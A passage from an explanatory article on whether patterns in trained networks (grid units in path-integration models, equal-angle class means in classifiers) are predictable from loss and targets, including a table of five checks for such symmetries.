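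Dorrell and Whittington also computed the best nonnegative code under different losses when neurons are scarce. A "linear" loss keeps rewarding the network for separating two positions that are already easy to tell apart, while a "nonlinear" loss rewards it only for separating positions that are still hard to distinguish.

| | Linear loss | Nonlinear loss |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several irregular fields |
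| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, place cells were best in all four cases. In these results, path integration plays a larger role than Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments alone would suggest, but only in combination with the right loss and a limit on resources. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves proposed in 2022 that grids would need further conditions, including a very large coding range and built-in error correction. According to Dorrell and Whittington, a later model by Schaeffer's group produced several aligned modules when suitable losses were added.

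### Whether the networks use their grid units

A network can develop grid units but not rely on them to track its position. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed different units from a trained network. Path integration depended on units with band-like activity (stripes across the room), but not on units with high grid scores.

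Dorrell and Whittington describe an explanation that Chu and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the network splits movement in the plane into two one-dimensional problems. For each direction, a ring of units tracks position along that direction, which produces the bands. The network then combines the bands into grids because its targets favour grids. On this account, the grid units belong to the output stage.

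This differs from the leading model of the brain's grid cells, in which the grid cells themselves take part in the updating. In that model, some cells respond to both a grid position and a direction of movement, and pass activity on to cells whose grids are shifted in that direction. Recordings from the entorhinal cortex show such cells, along with connections consistent with the model. None of the trained networks that Dorrell and Whittington reviewed used this mechanism, so similar-looking grids do not guarantee a similar computation.

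### The five checks

| Check | Equal angles between class means | Hexagonal grid units |
|---|---|---|
| Named | All reorderings of the classes | Shifts and 60-degree turns that map the lattice onto itself |
| Not built in | Passes | Passes, but the target can favour one wavelength |
| Exceeds a null baseline | Passes for the collapse within classes; the angles need comparison with random vectors | Passes with well-chosen softmax targets; mostly fails with others, whose scores resemble those of filtered noise |
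| Recurs across runs | Found in 21 combinations of network and dataset; no test with new seeds | Depends on the target, and on the seed in some settings |
| Used by the network | Yes, since the final layer reads the class means directly | Apparently not for path integration, in the network that Schøyen and colleagues tested |

The second check concerns only the architecture, so it does not detect a pattern that researchers have built into the target. Grid units pass it even when someone has chosen the target because it produces grids. Researchers can control for this by keeping the task and changing the encoding, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

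The class means pass the fifth check easily. The network's scores are a linear function of the last activations, so moving an activation from one class mean to another necessarily changes the answer. Passing the check shows that the network uses the positions of the class means, but not that the equal angles between them help it.

Balanced labels make all classes equivalent, and the class means keep this symmetry in full if there are enough dimensions. Grid cells keep only part of their target's symmetry. Evenly spread place cells with round fields make all positions and directions equivalent, apart from the walls of the room, but a hexagonal lattice is unchanged by only some shifts and rotations. In this respect the lattice resembles Anderson's crystal, and "symmetry breaking" describes it better than "emergent symmetry".

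### What a predictable pattern reveals

If a symmetry follows from the loss and the labels, finding it in ten retrained networks mainly confirms that training found a good solution and reveals little about the images or the room. Departures from the predicted symmetry are more likely to show what the network has learned about its inputs. For example, two class means may stay slightly closer than predicted, or the activations for some test images may lie between "cat" and "dog". Earlier layers may also preserve similarities that the last layer has removed.

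Inferring a pattern's purpose from the pattern itself is also risky because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, different objectives can have the same solution and one objective can have several. Hexagonal units can arise without velocity input, so their presence does not show that a network performs path integration, and a network that performs it well may have no hexagonal units. A trained network with grid units shows that a particular combination of task, target and constraints can produce them, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the brain faces the same combination.

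A derivation is useful in practice because it predicts what should happen when the target changes. Wider place cells should give wider grids, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that they did. Classes of unequal size should move the class means away from equal angles, and a network trained on random labels should still approach equal angles if it memorises the labels. Few other symmetries in trained networks come with predictions this specific.
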